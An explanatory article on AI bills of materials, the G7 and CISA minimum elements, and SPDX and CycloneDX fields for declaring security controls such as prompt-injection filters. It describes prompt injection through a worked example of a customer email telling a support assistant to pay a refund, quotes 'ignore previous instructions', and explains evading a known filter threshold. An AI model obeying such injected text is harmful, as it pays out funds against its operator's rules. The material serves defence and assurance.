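# Can a bill of materials record and verify an AI system's security controls?

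## What is an AI bill of materials, and what does its security section list?

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of an AI system's models, the datasets that went into them, the supporting software, and how these depend on one another. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components that suppliers of conventional software give their customers. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidance on what an AIBOM, which they call an "SBOM for AI", should contain. Part of the guidance covers security controls, which are measures to prevent, detect or limit an attack. A supplier can use that part to state, for example, that its product screens out malicious instructions or that its model was trained to withstand attack.

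Statements like these are unusual in an inventory. A customer can often check that a listed component is present, but checking that a product resists attack is a different kind of task. The difference is easiest to see in how SBOMs are used for ordinary software.

### Finding a vulnerable library

Developers usually assemble much of a program from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common tasks, and those libraries contain further libraries. The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) represents this structure as a tree, with the finished product at the top and its components, and their components, below. An SBOM records this tree in a format that other software can search.

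The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes what happens when nobody has a ready record of the components nested inside their software. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their own activity. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a contributed feature for looking up stored data, which unknowingly gave attackers a way to take control of any machine that ran the library. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and someone else made it public before the maintainers had released a fix. By then developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and no full list existed of those packages or the organisations running them. The library often sat several layers down in a product that a company had bought from someone else, where common scanning methods had trouble finding it. One US cabinet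 department reported that protecting its own networks took 33,000 hours. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compiled a public list of affected products during the emergency.

With an SBOM for every product, most of that search becomes a database query. A security team takes the library's name and affected versions from the public warning and looks for a match in each inventory. When it finds one, it follows the recorded dependencies from the library up to the package that includes it, and then to the product that includes the package. If a complete inventory doesn't list the component, the recipient should be able to conclude that the newly reported flaw does not affect them. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives this as a reason for listing indirect dependencies as well as direct ones.

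The review board consulted nearly 80 organisations, and according to FedScoop none of them had used software bills of materials (SBOMs) to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Some had no SBOMs, which the board attributed to a lack of standard data formats. The Log4j incident is therefore better evidence that people needed SBOMs than that SBOMs work in an emergency, and the board itself recommended improving the tools. The principle is still sound, because a product either contains a copy of Log4j or it doesn't.

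### From software to AI

The US government set its baseline for SBOMs shortly before the Log4j emergency. An executive order of 12 May 2021 gave the Commerce Department 60 days to define the minimum contents of an SBOM, and the department published them on 12 July. They include seven data fields: the supplier's name, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, the dependency relationship, the author of the SBOM data and a timestamp. Most of these fields identify a component well enough that someone can look it up elsewhere, for instance in a database of known vulnerabilities, but none of them records whether the component is secure.

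An AI system fits this scheme only in part. Its code has names and versions like any other code, but much of its behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) to fit a large body of data. The seven fields don't record what the data was or how the training went. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that discussion of AIBOMs has increased in the past few years among security specialists, standards bodies, government agencies and companies that sell supply-chain tools.

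The G7 took up the idea through its Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the heads of its members' national cybersecurity agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs’ statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (2025) lists a discussion paper on an SBOM for AI among the projects considered in Ottawa in May 2025. The German agency BSI's page, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dates the concept paper that followed to 12 June. The concept paper grouped the information an AI inventory should hold under broad headings and left the details for later. Experts from the member agencies worked on the details from August 2025 to February 2026, adding some headings and dropping others, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements of an SBOM for AI on 12 May 2026. The French agency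 ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them as a way to map the AI supply chain and respond faster to vulnerabilities and breaches, which extends the purpose of an ordinary SBOM to AI components.

On 29 July 2026, CISA and seventeen partner organisations replaced the 2021 baseline for software in general. They added ten fields, including a hash of each component and a signature by the SBOM's author. The NSA (2026), one of the partners, stressed that the updated elements apply to all types of software, including AI. But CISA added no fields specific to AI and referred readers to the G7 text for those. A supplier of an AI system starts from the general elements and adds the G7 elements. The general list has no field for security controls, so a supplier who wants to declare one has to follow the G7 text.

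The working group sorted its elements into seven clusters. Metadata describes the inventory document itself, including its author, version and date. The other six are system-level properties, models, dataset properties, infrastructure, security properties, and key performance indicators.

### The security properties cluster

Four elements make up the security cluster, and three of them are short. *Security compliance* lists any cybersecurity standards and certifications the producer has obtained for the model or system. *Cybersecurity policy information* links to documentation on the producer's security.txt file, a short text file that companies place at a standard web address to tell researchers how to report a flaw. *Vulnerability referencing* links to a database with information on how exploitable the product's known vulnerabilities are. The working group says it is meant to help users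 decide whether to deploy a model in a setting where those vulnerabilities matter. All three refer the reader to a source outside the bill of materials, either a certificate, a contact or a database that its owner can keep current.

*Security controls* is the element in which a supplier describes its defences. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines it as a description of the general and AI-specific controls that the supplier has implemented, and allows a link to the framework or guideline that the supplier followed. The examples on the general side include encryption, access controls, authentication for programs that call the system, and physical and administrative measures. On the AI side there are four:

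- adversarial robustness training;
- prompt-injection controls and tools for language models and agents;
- input and output filters;
- data-level controls, for curating the training data.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers customers' emails for online shops and can issue refunds. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives.

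Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in an AI system's input, directly or inside a document that the system reads, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and all other text as one stream, and has no dependable way of telling which instructions to obey. Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to handle customers' emails and tells it to "refund only damaged goods". A customer could end a complaint with a line saying that the manager has approved a full refund and that the assistant should pay it at once. If the assistant pays, the injection has succeeded. *Input threats*, part of a guide by OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, groups prompt injection with evasion, where the attacker crafts an input to get past a decision the system makes. Both attacks go through the normal input of a working product,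 so the attacker does not need to break into anything.

A filter is software that screens a model's inputs or outputs. The crudest kind searches for suspicious phrases. A more capable kind uses a second, smaller model to score how much each email looks like an attack, and blocks those that score above a threshold. The company chooses the threshold, and raising it blocks fewer honest customers who write in an unusual way but lets more attacks through.

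Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developers attack their own model, collect the attacks that succeed, train the model on those attacks together with the responses it should have given, and then attack it again. They hope the model will then resist similar attacks without outside help. Data-level controls, which come even earlier, are decisions about what goes into the training data, such as removing documents that an outsider may have planted to corrupt the model.

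These four examples overlap. A filter that looks for injected instructions is both a prompt-injection control and an input filter, and the general list has its own entry for anomaly detection and filters, so the company could reasonably declare the same software in three places. More important, the examples are different kinds of things. A filter is a program, with a name, a version and a file on a disk. Adversarial training is a past event that leaves behind only a set of weights, which might be slightly different without it. The same is true of data curation. An inventory format developed for listing programs has no obvious way to list these events.

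### What the entry leaves out

Suppose the company fills in the element with "Prompt-injection filter on inputs. Adversarial robustness training." This entry describes implemented controls, which is all the working group's definition requires. How much does the shop that buys the assistant learn from it?

The shop does not learn which filter this is or what threshold the company chose. It also does not learn whether the filter checks the emails, which an attacker would target, or only the messages that staff type into a chat window. It gets no test result, so it cannot tell a filter that stops nearly every attack from one that stops a third of them. The control has no date either. The G7 elements include several timestamps, but they record when someone last changed the inventory, the model or the system, so a timestamp could be from last week even if nobody has tested the filter for two years.

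An empty entry is also hard to interpret. For some facts, such as a version number or a hash, the working group tells the author to mark the value as unknown if it is not available. For the general elements, CISA wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. The definition of the security controls element contains no such instruction. If the company doesn't mention output filters, the shop cannot tell whether the assistant has none, the company regards them as confidential, or the person who compiled the inventory never asked.

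The G7 list includes an element for measurements called *security metrics*. The working group describes it as metrics for evaluating the security characteristics of the system or the models in it, such as robustness against manipulation by third parties. But this element belongs to the key performance indicators cluster, alongside figures such as uptime and response time, and the working group states no link between a metric there and the control it measures. If the company reports a robustness score of 94%, that score could come from testing the bare model or the model with its filter switched on, and the test could have used injection attacks or garbled spelling. The score may be due entirely to the filter, and the adversarial training may have achieved nothing, but a reader who sees the two controls in one cluster and the score in another can't tell.

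The working group describes its list as a minimum that is open to expansion, and it places the details of implementation outside its scope. It did not set out to write a test standard. A supplier can add a test report but does not have to, because all the elements are voluntary. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with the parallel obligations in the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

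Specialists who had worked on AIBOMs welcomed the text, with reservations. Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, praised it in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* but thought "minimum" was the wrong label for a list of optional data types that could be useful, which Friedman considered potential elements. Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats makes security software, estimated that the text covers 80 to 90% of what is needed but found its treatment of runtime, when the software is in use, inadequate. That gap may be tolerable for most of an inventory, but it is large for security controls, because a filter protects people only at runtime.

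The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also concedes that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself to improve supply chain security. It proposes connecting the inventory to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This is good advice for components, because a scanner can take the filter's name and version from the inventory and report that this version has a known bug. But the scanner won't show whether the filter, even when bug-free and up to date, recognises an instruction planted in a customer's email.

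The group also deliberately left out a separate element for an AI system's degree of autonomy. It considered including one to help readers judge how much damage a compromise could do, but decided against it because member countries may handle autonomy in different ways, including through safety rules. Without this information, readers may not be able to tell how much a listed control's failures matter. For example, two assistants may list the same filter, which misses one attack in fifty. Those misses are a nuisance if the assistant can only draft replies for a human to approve, but thieves could exploit them if it can pay out refunds.

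### Why a component can be matched and a property cannot

Adding fields for the test result, the threshold and the date would help, but the inventory would still not be as good for controls as it is for libraries, because of how a reader checks an entry for a component.

The main tool is the cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. The widely used hash function SHA-256 returns 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line note or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. The supplier lists the hash of the shipped file in the inventory, and the customer computes the hash of the file they received and compares the two. If the hashes differ, the customer does not have the listed file.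 If they match, the files are, for all practical purposes, identical.

In 2021 the US Department of Commerce recommended, but did not require, using hashes to confirm that a product contains the approved version of a component and to detect unauthorised changes. Hashes can serve both purposes in AI too. The G7 elements for models include a hash value, which the supplier can compute over the weights, and the name of the algorithm that produced it, which is needed to repeat the calculation.

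Many customers use an AI model over the internet and never receive its weights, so they have no file to compare with the hash in the inventory and must take the hash on trust. The Commerce Department faced a similar problem with online software in 2021 and recommended that, in the short term, cloud providers assert that they keep an SBOM internally. That may have been practical at the time, but it gave customers only an assertion when they should have evidence.

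To sign a document digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from it. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the value belongs to that document and that key. A valid signature on an SBOM therefore establishes that the holder of the key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. If the company that sells the assistant lists a filter it never installed and signs the list, the signature will still verify. Accuracy, coverage and completeness are explicitly outside CISA's minimum elements, and CISA treats them as separate from the qualities a signature secures.

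A customer who doubts a supplier's list of components can check it without the supplier's help. CISA suggests using open-source repositories and binary analysis, which means examining the finished program to see which components it contains. The customer can then compare the result with the list.

The property "resists prompt injection" has no file to hash. The filter and the model do have files, and matching hashes would show that the customer has this filter and these weights. But a useless filter's hash matches just as well as a good one's, and the hash of the weights doesn't show whether the model went through months of adversarial training or none.

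The property is also a claim about how the assistant behaves across a range of inputs that nobody can list. An attacker can phrase the demand for a refund in any language, spread it over several emails, or hide it in an attached invoice, and any test covers only a sample of these variations. The result depends on who picked the sample, how hard they tried and what they counted as a success, so two honest testers can get different numbers for the same assistant. By contrast, two people who search the same files for the Log4j library should get the same answer unless one of them makes a mistake.

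### Four questions about a listed control

A shop that wants to rely on the assistant's filter needs answers to four questions, because knowing whether a filter exists isn't enough.

1. Does the control exist?
2. Does it run on the traffic that matters?
3. Does it work?
4. Is that still so?

Checking whether a security control exists is closest to what an SBOM already handles. If the filter is a program and the customer has a copy of it, a hash may be enough to confirm that it exists. Adversarial training happened in the past, so the customer needs some evidence of what the developers did.

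A control can exist and still not be in use. The company may have bought the filter and switched it off because it slowed the assistant down, or applied it to typed messages and forgotten about attachments. Similarly, adversarial training of the main model does nothing for routine emails if the company sends them to a different model because it is cheaper. Checking whether a control is in use requires knowing how requests travel through the running system, which a list of parts does not show. The G7 elements include a description of data flows between components, which helps, but the supplier writes that description too.

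Testing is needed to find out how well the control works. A useful result would have to include how often attacks get through, what kinds of attacks they were, and how many legitimate emails the filter blocked, since a filter could stop every injection by blocking every email.

The fourth question arises because the first three answers go out of date. Companies update models, adjust thresholds and connect new sources of documents, while attackers look for phrasings that the last round of tests did not include. In 2021, the US Department of Commerce noticed the same problem with SBOMs, which are mostly static while knowledge of the software's vulnerabilities keeps growing. It recommended keeping vulnerability data in a separate place and linking to it, and the G7 group also chose a link for vulnerabilities. A filter's effectiveness can also change without any change to its code, because a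 new attack can defeat it. Yet for security controls the group chose a written description, and the only link it mentions is to the framework or guideline behind the control.

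## How can a control be recorded precisely enough to be tested?

Some specialists doubt that suppliers can usefully list their security controls yet. In a June 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson called the G7's security controls element open-ended at best. They warned that some elements of the G7 text may need considerable standardisation before different organisations could fill them in consistently.

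Suppose the company that sells the customer-support assistant enters "prompt injection controls: yes". Another supplier of a similar product might list two filters, a human approval step and a sentence in the model's instructions telling it to ignore orders found in emails. A third might enter nothing, because it thinks of its filter as spam protection. A shop comparing the three inventories would learn more about how each supplier fills in forms than about which assistant is safer. Friedman and Leiserson describe two problems as unsolved, namely where a list of controls and guardrails should stop and how to describe each control so that customers understand it.

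They would begin with fields that suppliers can already fill in, that help when a new threat appears, and that vary little between suppliers. For each dataset, their basic AIBOM would list the name, version or date, location, licence, supplier, creator, data sensitivity, and a hash or similar value. For each model, it would list the name, version, identifiers, licence, supplier, original developer, the models it derives from, and a hash. Both lists include links to supporting documentation.

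The memo also contains draft legislation that would give a government official 540 days to set the minimum elements and require the official to consider 21 named fields. None of these fields is for security controls. The closest is a dataset's cleaning and filtering history, which overlaps with the G7's data-level controls, but Friedman and Leiserson consider even that poorly defined as of 2026. The documentation links could point to test reports, but these would be text for people to read, which software may not be able to process.

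There is still a good case for listing controls, much of it from the same memo. Many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the field for a dataset's origin will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson want to keep the field and mark the gap as a known unknown, because this could help shift norms towards disclosure. The same reasoning applies to controls. An entry such as "output filter: not disclosed" shows a shop what to ask about, which it might never think of if the field were missing.

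They also point out that if a customer discovers that a product deviates from its bill of materials, the deviation can be a breach of contract on its face. That gives suppliers a reason to be accurate, but only if the entry is specific enough to be wrong. A supplier that promises "prompt injection controls: yes" keeps its promise even if its filter only searches for the phrase "ignore previous instructions". If the supplier instead names the filter and the channels it covers, it breaks its promise by leaving any of those channels unfiltered.

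The objection is strongest against a universal list that every supplier must fill in the same way, and Friedman and Leiserson themselves expect AIBOM fields to grow over time. A single shop and its supplier don't have to wait for the industry to agree on a vocabulary. They need one requirement they both understand and a file format that can record the supplier's answer.

### What SPDX has room for

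The two widely used bill-of-materials formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. They are the only two left on CISA's list since its July 2026 update, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026). SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation and has been an international standard since 2021. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, divides the format into profiles, each a set of fields for one subject. Two of the new profiles cover AI and datasets.

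*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers chose the fields for these two profiles. By May 2024 the working group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants. It considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. The group valued adoption above completeness, so a field had to be relevant, there had to be a way to represent it, and members had to agree that it was necessary. The group postponed more ambitious fields to later versions. A field for security controls would probably have failed on representation, for the reasons Friedman and Leiserson give.

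The SPDX 3.0.1 specification (SPDX, 2024) defines 15 fields specifically for AI packages (models or applications built on them). All are optional and none is for security controls, but a determined supplier could record a good deal of information about controls in them.

| SPDX field | What the company could enter | Form |
|---|---|---|
| informationAboutApplication | A filter screens emails before the model reads them | Free text |
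| informationAboutTraining | The developers used adversarial training | Free text |
| modelDataPreprocessing | They removed suspicious documents from the training data | Free text |
| limitation | The filter does not cover attachments | Free text |
| standardCompliance | The name of a security standard | Free text |
| metric | Injection attempts blocked: 0.94 | Name and value |
| metricDecisionThreshold | Injection attempts blocked: 0.80 | Name and value |
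| safetyRiskAssessment | Nothing about controls | One of four levels |

SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* field records a product's general safety risk under an EU method for consumer protection authorities and similar bodies. Its only possible values are serious, high, medium and low, so an assistant with a filter and one without could both be "medium".

The two metric fields are more useful. SPDX allows a metric to describe robustness, among other qualities, and each threshold should match a metric. If the filter is itself a small model, the company can give it its own entry, which shows that the 0.94 and the 0.80 belong to the filter and not to the assistant as a whole. The G7 elements don't make that link. But the SPDX fields take a name and a value, with no obvious place for the number and type of attacks in the test, its date or the tester. These details would have to go into free text,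 which a person can read but a program can't reliably compare across suppliers.

The SPDX field *autonomyType* covers something the G7 group left out. It records whether the system is fully automated or a human takes part in its decisions, with a third value for suppliers who prefer not to say. The distinction is crude, but a shop would learn from it whether anyone has to approve a refund before the assistant pays it.

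A later version of SPDX may treat controls properly. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 on 26 January 2026, for testing only, and warned that features might change before the stable release. The SPDX site had no later version news as of June 2026, so the stable version was still 3.0.1, from December 2024. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) puts a profile for threats and controls on the roadmap to a second candidate. Bennet, who co-chairs the group behind the AI and dataset profiles, plans to connect the new profile to ATT&CK and D3FEND, catalogues of attackers' and defenders' techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Shared names would meet part of the objection about vocabulary, because two suppliers could use the same term for the same kind of filter, but the shop would still need to know how well each filter works.

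### A filter can be a component, a claim or both

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, the software security body. Its version history lists 1.7, from October 2025, as the newest version, and the project is preparing version 2.0. The standards body Ecma International ratified version 1.6 in June 2024 and, according to the text of the standard, adopted version 1.7 in December 2025.

The simplest way to record the assistant's filter in CycloneDX is to list it with the other software:

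```json
{
  "type": "application",
  "name": "inbound-filter",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5d1c..." } ]
}
```

The shop can search for this entry and compare its hash, as it would for any other piece of software.

The CycloneDX object model accepts configurations as components, so the company could also list the settings file that contains the filter's threshold. Changing the threshold would then change that file's hash. If the assistant calls a filter that another company runs over the internet, the filter belongs under *services*, where the supplier can describe the connection and the direction in which data flows, but there is no file to hash. The company can also mark its list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown. If it marks the list as complete and no output filter appears on it, the shop can conclude that the company is declaring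 none.

Even with these refinements, a component entry shows only that the filter exists. A supplier has to describe what the filter does in a claim, which is a specific statement that a named target has a named property. The supplier should provide both the entry and the claim, because the claim has to identify the exact version tested, and the component entry identifies it well.

Adversarial training has no component entry because it is a past event. The company can list the model and perhaps the collection of attacks used as training data, but listing both doesn't show that the model was trained on those attacks. The company has to claim that it was, and it can make two very different claims.

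One claim is about the process. The company might claim that from March to May its developers trained the model on 40,000 successful attacks. CycloneDX has a section for this history called *formulation*, which can hold both the steps the supplier declares and those a tool observed. The other claim is about the result. It could be that, with the filter switched off, the model followed 8% of the injected instructions in a particular test, compared with 31% before the training.

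The claim that a model was adversarially trained and the claim that it resists attacks can each be true without the other. The training may have worked only against attacks similar to those in the dataset, and the model may resist attacks because the company switched to a better base model rather than because of the training. The claim about the result matters more to a shop buying the model, because the shop needs it to resist attacks. The claim about the training is still useful because it helps an assessor choose test attacks that were not in the dataset.

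### From "yes" to a testable claim

The company's "prompt injection controls: yes" could become something like this:

> On 2 November 2026 our security team tested support-assistant 5.2. Its filter, inbound-filter 2.3.1, blocks text that scores above 0.80. It screens email text, chat messages and order notes, but not attachments. On the three channels it screens, it blocked 940 of 1,000 injection attempts and 20 of 2,000 harmless messages.

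This statement is useful because a shop could dispute every part of it. But it is written in prose, and a company with hundreds of suppliers would want to search and compare such statements automatically. CycloneDX has had a structured format for them since version 1.6, released in April 2024, in a section called *declarations*. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* explains the section's parts.

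Recording a control precisely starts with a *requirement*, a sentence that describes what the product or its supplier should achieve. A group of requirements makes up a standard, which may be published or written by an organisation for itself. The shop might set this requirement: "Every channel that carries customers' text to the model passes through a prompt-injection filter."

The wording of this sentence matters because the assessor will score the company against it, but CycloneDX accepts anything from a precise test to a general principle. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation project, has a stricter format for describing controls. In OpenSSF's *ControlCatalog*, a control entry is incomplete without assessment requirements. OpenSSF's *Threats & Controls* describes a control as a specifically scoped safeguard with a clear objective, ideally with assessment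 requirements that an evaluator can apply directly. A supplier could be equally strict when it writes requirements for CycloneDX.

The *claim* is the supplier's answer to the requirement. It has a target, here support-assistant 5.2, and a predicate, which states what is supposed to be true of the target. The predicate needs careful wording. In the guide's example, the requirement is that all developers receive security training, and the predicate is that developers have taken a particular course and passed the final test. But according to the reasoning attached to the claim, 70% of them have been trained this year. A program that reads only the predicates would miss the other 30%. The company should therefore name the three channels in its predicate instead of writing that the filter "screens customers' text".

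*Evidence* supports the claim. It can be a test result, a measurement, a survey or an expert's opinion, and it should include, according to the guide, details of how it was produced, such as the relevant settings. Direct evidence is preferred under the guide, so a test for a weakness counts for more than a company handbook that tells developers to avoid it. For the assistant, the evidence is the test of 2 November, with its 1,000 attacks and 2,000 harmless messages. A full entry would also attach the test set or at least describe it. Each piece of evidence has a creation date and can name an author and a reviewer. It can also have an *expiry date*, after which it no longer counts. The company sets this three months ahead.

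*Counter-evidence* is evidence against the claim, and a supplier who wants to look good has a motive to leave it out. In the assistant's case, the team reviewed the settings and found that text from attachments reaches the model unfiltered. This contradicts the idea that the claim satisfies the requirement, though not the predicate itself, which names only the other three channels. The company can record the finding as counter-evidence, where a reader checking for problems will look first. CycloneDX also allows counter-claims, so the company could instead state "attachments are unfiltered" separately, with its own evidence.

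The *reasoning* explains how the evidence and counter-evidence bear on the claim. If there is a gap, the supplier can add a *mitigation strategy* that gives the planned change, a rough schedule and the expected effect. For example, the company might promise to start filtering attachments by March and, until then, to have a person approve any refund requested in an email with an attachment.

An *assessor* then gives the claims two scores between 0 and 1. The *conformance score* measures how well they satisfy the requirement. In one of the guide's examples, 70 of 100 employees have completed their training, so the score is 0.7. By the same method, the filter scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 because it covers three of four channels. The *confidence score* expresses how sure the assessor is. The guide gives no formula for it, so the assessor has to explain the number in words. A confidence of 0.6 might be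 reasonable after a single test that used only English text.

Finally, the people responsible add their *signatures*. They can separately sign a claim, a piece of evidence, an assessor's attestation or the whole file, so a testing firm could sign its results without vouching for anything else. Executives can also sign an affirmation that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The guide accepts scanned handwritten signatures but warns that they are less secure than digital ones.

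The extract below combines these parts, using the structure of the example in CycloneDX's *Attestations*. It leaves out the requirement's text, the mitigation strategy and most of the signature.

```json
"declarations": {
  "assessors": [
    { "bom-ref": "assessor-1",
      "thirdParty": false,
      "organization": { "name": "Supplier security team" } }
  ],
  "attestations": [
    { "assessor": "assessor-1",
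      "map": [
        { "requirement": "filter-every-channel",
          "claims": [ "claim-1" ],
          "conformance": {
            "score": 0.75,
            "rationale": "3 of 4 channels covered" },
          "confidence": {
            "score": 0.6,
            "rationale": "One test, English text only" } }
      ] }
  ],
  "claims": [
    { "bom-ref": "claim-1",
      "target": "support-assistant-5.2",
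      "predicate": "inbound-filter 2.3.1, threshold 0.80, screens email text, chat messages and order notes",
      "reasoning": "The test reached the filter on all three channels. Attachments bypass it.",
      "evidence": [ "test-1" ],
      "counterEvidence": [ "review-1" ] }
  ],
  "evidence": [
    { "bom-ref": "test-1",
      "description": "Blocked 940 of 1,000 injection attempts and 20 of 2,000 harmless messages",
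      "created": "2026-11-02T00:00:00+00:00",
      "expires": "2027-02-02T00:00:00+00:00" },
    { "bom-ref": "review-1",
      "description": "Text from attachments reaches the model unfiltered",
      "created": "2026-11-02T00:00:00+00:00" }
  ],
  "targets": {
    "components": [
      { "bom-ref": "support-assistant-5.2",
        "type": "application",
        "name": "support-assistant",
        "version": "5.2" }
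    ]
  },
  "signature": { "algorithm": "ES256", "value": "kP3x..." }
}
```

Each *bom-ref* is a label that other parts of the file can point to. A program can start at the requirement and follow the labels to the claim, then to the test and the finding about attachments. A shop with many suppliers could search for every product whose score on this requirement is below 1, or whose test results have expired. It could not run these searches on an entry like "prompt injection controls: yes".

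### What 0.75 means

The score is less exact than it looks, because counting channels is only one way to calculate it from the same facts. If attachments carry just 2% of the text that customers send, the company could argue for 0.98, because the filter screens the other 98%. A pessimist could argue for a score near 0, because an attacker who knows about the gap will put the instructions in an attachment every time.

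The guide's training example doesn't show this difficulty. An employee who has completed the course probably makes the company a little safer whatever the other 30 do, so a proportion is a fair summary. But attackers can choose their channel, and filtering the other three does nothing to stop an instruction in an attached invoice. A shop should therefore read the rationale and the counter-evidence before it considers the number.

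The test result also has no effect on the 0.75. The requirement covers only whether a filter is in place on each channel, so a filter that blocked 100 of the 1,000 attacks would get the same score as one that blocked 940. To measure effectiveness, the shop needs a second requirement, for example that the filter blocks at least 90% of the attacks in an agreed test and no more than 2% of harmless messages. The assistant's filter, at 94% and 1%, would score 1 on that. The guide advises suppliers to break a requirement into several claims where that helps. Keeping the two scores separate is better than averaging them, because the shop could not tell from an average of 0.875 either that the filter is fairly good or that attachments bypass it.

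### A valid file can contain a false statement

Software can check that the scores in the company's file lie between 0 and 1, that the dates are valid, that every label points to something, and that the signatures verify. The file would pass all these checks even if the security team never ran the test and invented the figure of 940. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX added *citations*, which record who contributed a piece of information and when. A shop could use these to trace the figure to a person or a tool, but not to tell whether the figure was right.

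A precise false entry is easier to expose than a vague one. If the company claims that the filter screens order notes, the shop can put an injected instruction in an order note and check whether the filter catches it. One missed attack wouldn't disprove the claim, since the company admits that the filter misses 6% of attacks, but if twenty obvious attempts in a row got through, the shop would have good grounds to complain.

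The scores are harder to dispute because they are judgements, and the supplier may be the one who makes them. CycloneDX allows assessors to be internal teams or outside organisations, and the *thirdParty* field records which kind. In the extract it is "false", so the shop can see that the company assessed itself, although the company also fills in that field.

The company could even raise its score to 1 without lying or improving the filter. The guide lets organisations write their own standards, so the company could replace the shop's requirement with its own: "Email text, chat messages and order notes pass through a prompt-injection filter." The filter would then cover all three required channels. The finding about attachments would no longer count against any requirement, so the company could drop it from the file, but instructions hidden in attached invoices would reach the model as easily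 as before.

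## Why is a supplier's own statement about its controls hard to check?

A shop that receives the company's declarations file may want to check it before letting the assistant pay refunds. It can start by sending the assistant a few test emails that contain injected instructions, but it will then have difficulty matching the assistant's replies to the controls in the file.

### What a refusal leaves open

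The company runs the assistant on its own servers, so the shop sees only what goes in and what comes out. Suppose a tester at the shop writes to complain about a late parcel and adds a line saying that the manager has approved a full refund. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't refund this order." The attack has failed, but any of these events could explain the reply:

- The inbound filter scored the email above its threshold and blocked it, and the company's software sent a stock apology.
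- The filter missed the injection, but the model ignored it because of its adversarial training.
- The model followed the shop's own rule to refund only damaged goods, and would have refused an honest customer with a late parcel in the same way.
- The model tried to pay, and the payment software rejected the amount.
- The model agreed to pay, and an output filter replaced its reply.

A company with no filter could pass this test because of the refund rule. If it had listed a filter anyway, the shop might take the refusal as confirmation that the filter exists. But the rule covers only refunds, so an injection that asked for another customer's address might succeed.

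The tester can narrow the possibilities by sending a plain refund request without the line about the manager. If the assistant refuses in the same words, the refund rule is the most likely explanation. If it answers differently, either the filter or the model probably reacted to the injected line. A faster reply suggests the filter, because a blocked email never reaches the slower main model, but a busy server can hide the difference. Only the company can tell for certain, by switching off the filter and resending the original email or by reading the filter's logs.

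The shop learns more from a successful attack. If the refund goes out, every layer that was running failed to stop that email. The shop still can't conclude that the company has no filter, because the company admits that its filter misses some attacks.

### Good reasons for secrecy

The shop could ask the company for the filter's threshold, the hidden instructions it gives the model, and some of the attacks used in training. The company will probably decline, with good reason. If the filter is on sale or free to download, an attacker who knows that it blocks anything scoring above 0.80 can get a copy and reword an email until it scores 0.79. The attack then works the first time, so the company's logs show no earlier failed attempts. A competitor could also copy the instructions and training examples, which cost money to develop.

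But a company with a poor filter, or no filter, can give the same reason, so the shop can't tell whether the supplier is being cautious or is embarrassed about its controls.

The company may not know whether its own statement is accurate. If it rents its main model from a large developer, its entry for adversarial training only repeats what the developer told it, which may be very little. The shop that buys from the company then relies on a statement the company can't check.

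### True of almost anything

Secrecy encourages vague wording. Suppose the company writes that its model "has undergone adversarial robustness training", which is close to the phrase in the G7 list. This would be true whether one engineer spent an afternoon training the model on a dozen attacks or a team worked on it for half a year. The shop couldn't disprove the statement from the assistant's replies, because the company promises no results.

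A phrase like "robust protection against prompt injection" sounds like a promise about results, but it is no easier to disprove, since the company can call every successful attack a rare exception.

### The same filter in a different system

Precise wording isn't enough, because a control's effect depends on the system around it. The company's filter blocked 940 of 1,000 attacks in a test that used only English. Suppose a shop in Warsaw adds a service that translates Polish emails into English for the model, and the filter checks each email before translation. An injection written in Polish may get a low score from the filter and then reach the model in English.

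In this case, the filter is the listed version, its hash matches, and the test result is genuine. The weakness comes from the order of two steps, which neither the filter's entry nor the translation service's would show. The 94% figure therefore describes how the filter performs against a particular set of attacks in a particular arrangement of parts. The company controls the filter but not what the shop connects to the assistant, and it can't honestly vouch for connections it has never seen.

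### Who gains from a high score

Suppose two companies bid for the shop's business. One truthfully reports that its filter blocks 94% of attacks. The other reports 99% for a filter it has never tested. The shop can't check either number, so it has some reason to pick the company with the higher one. If it does, the honest company loses the sale because it reported its real result.

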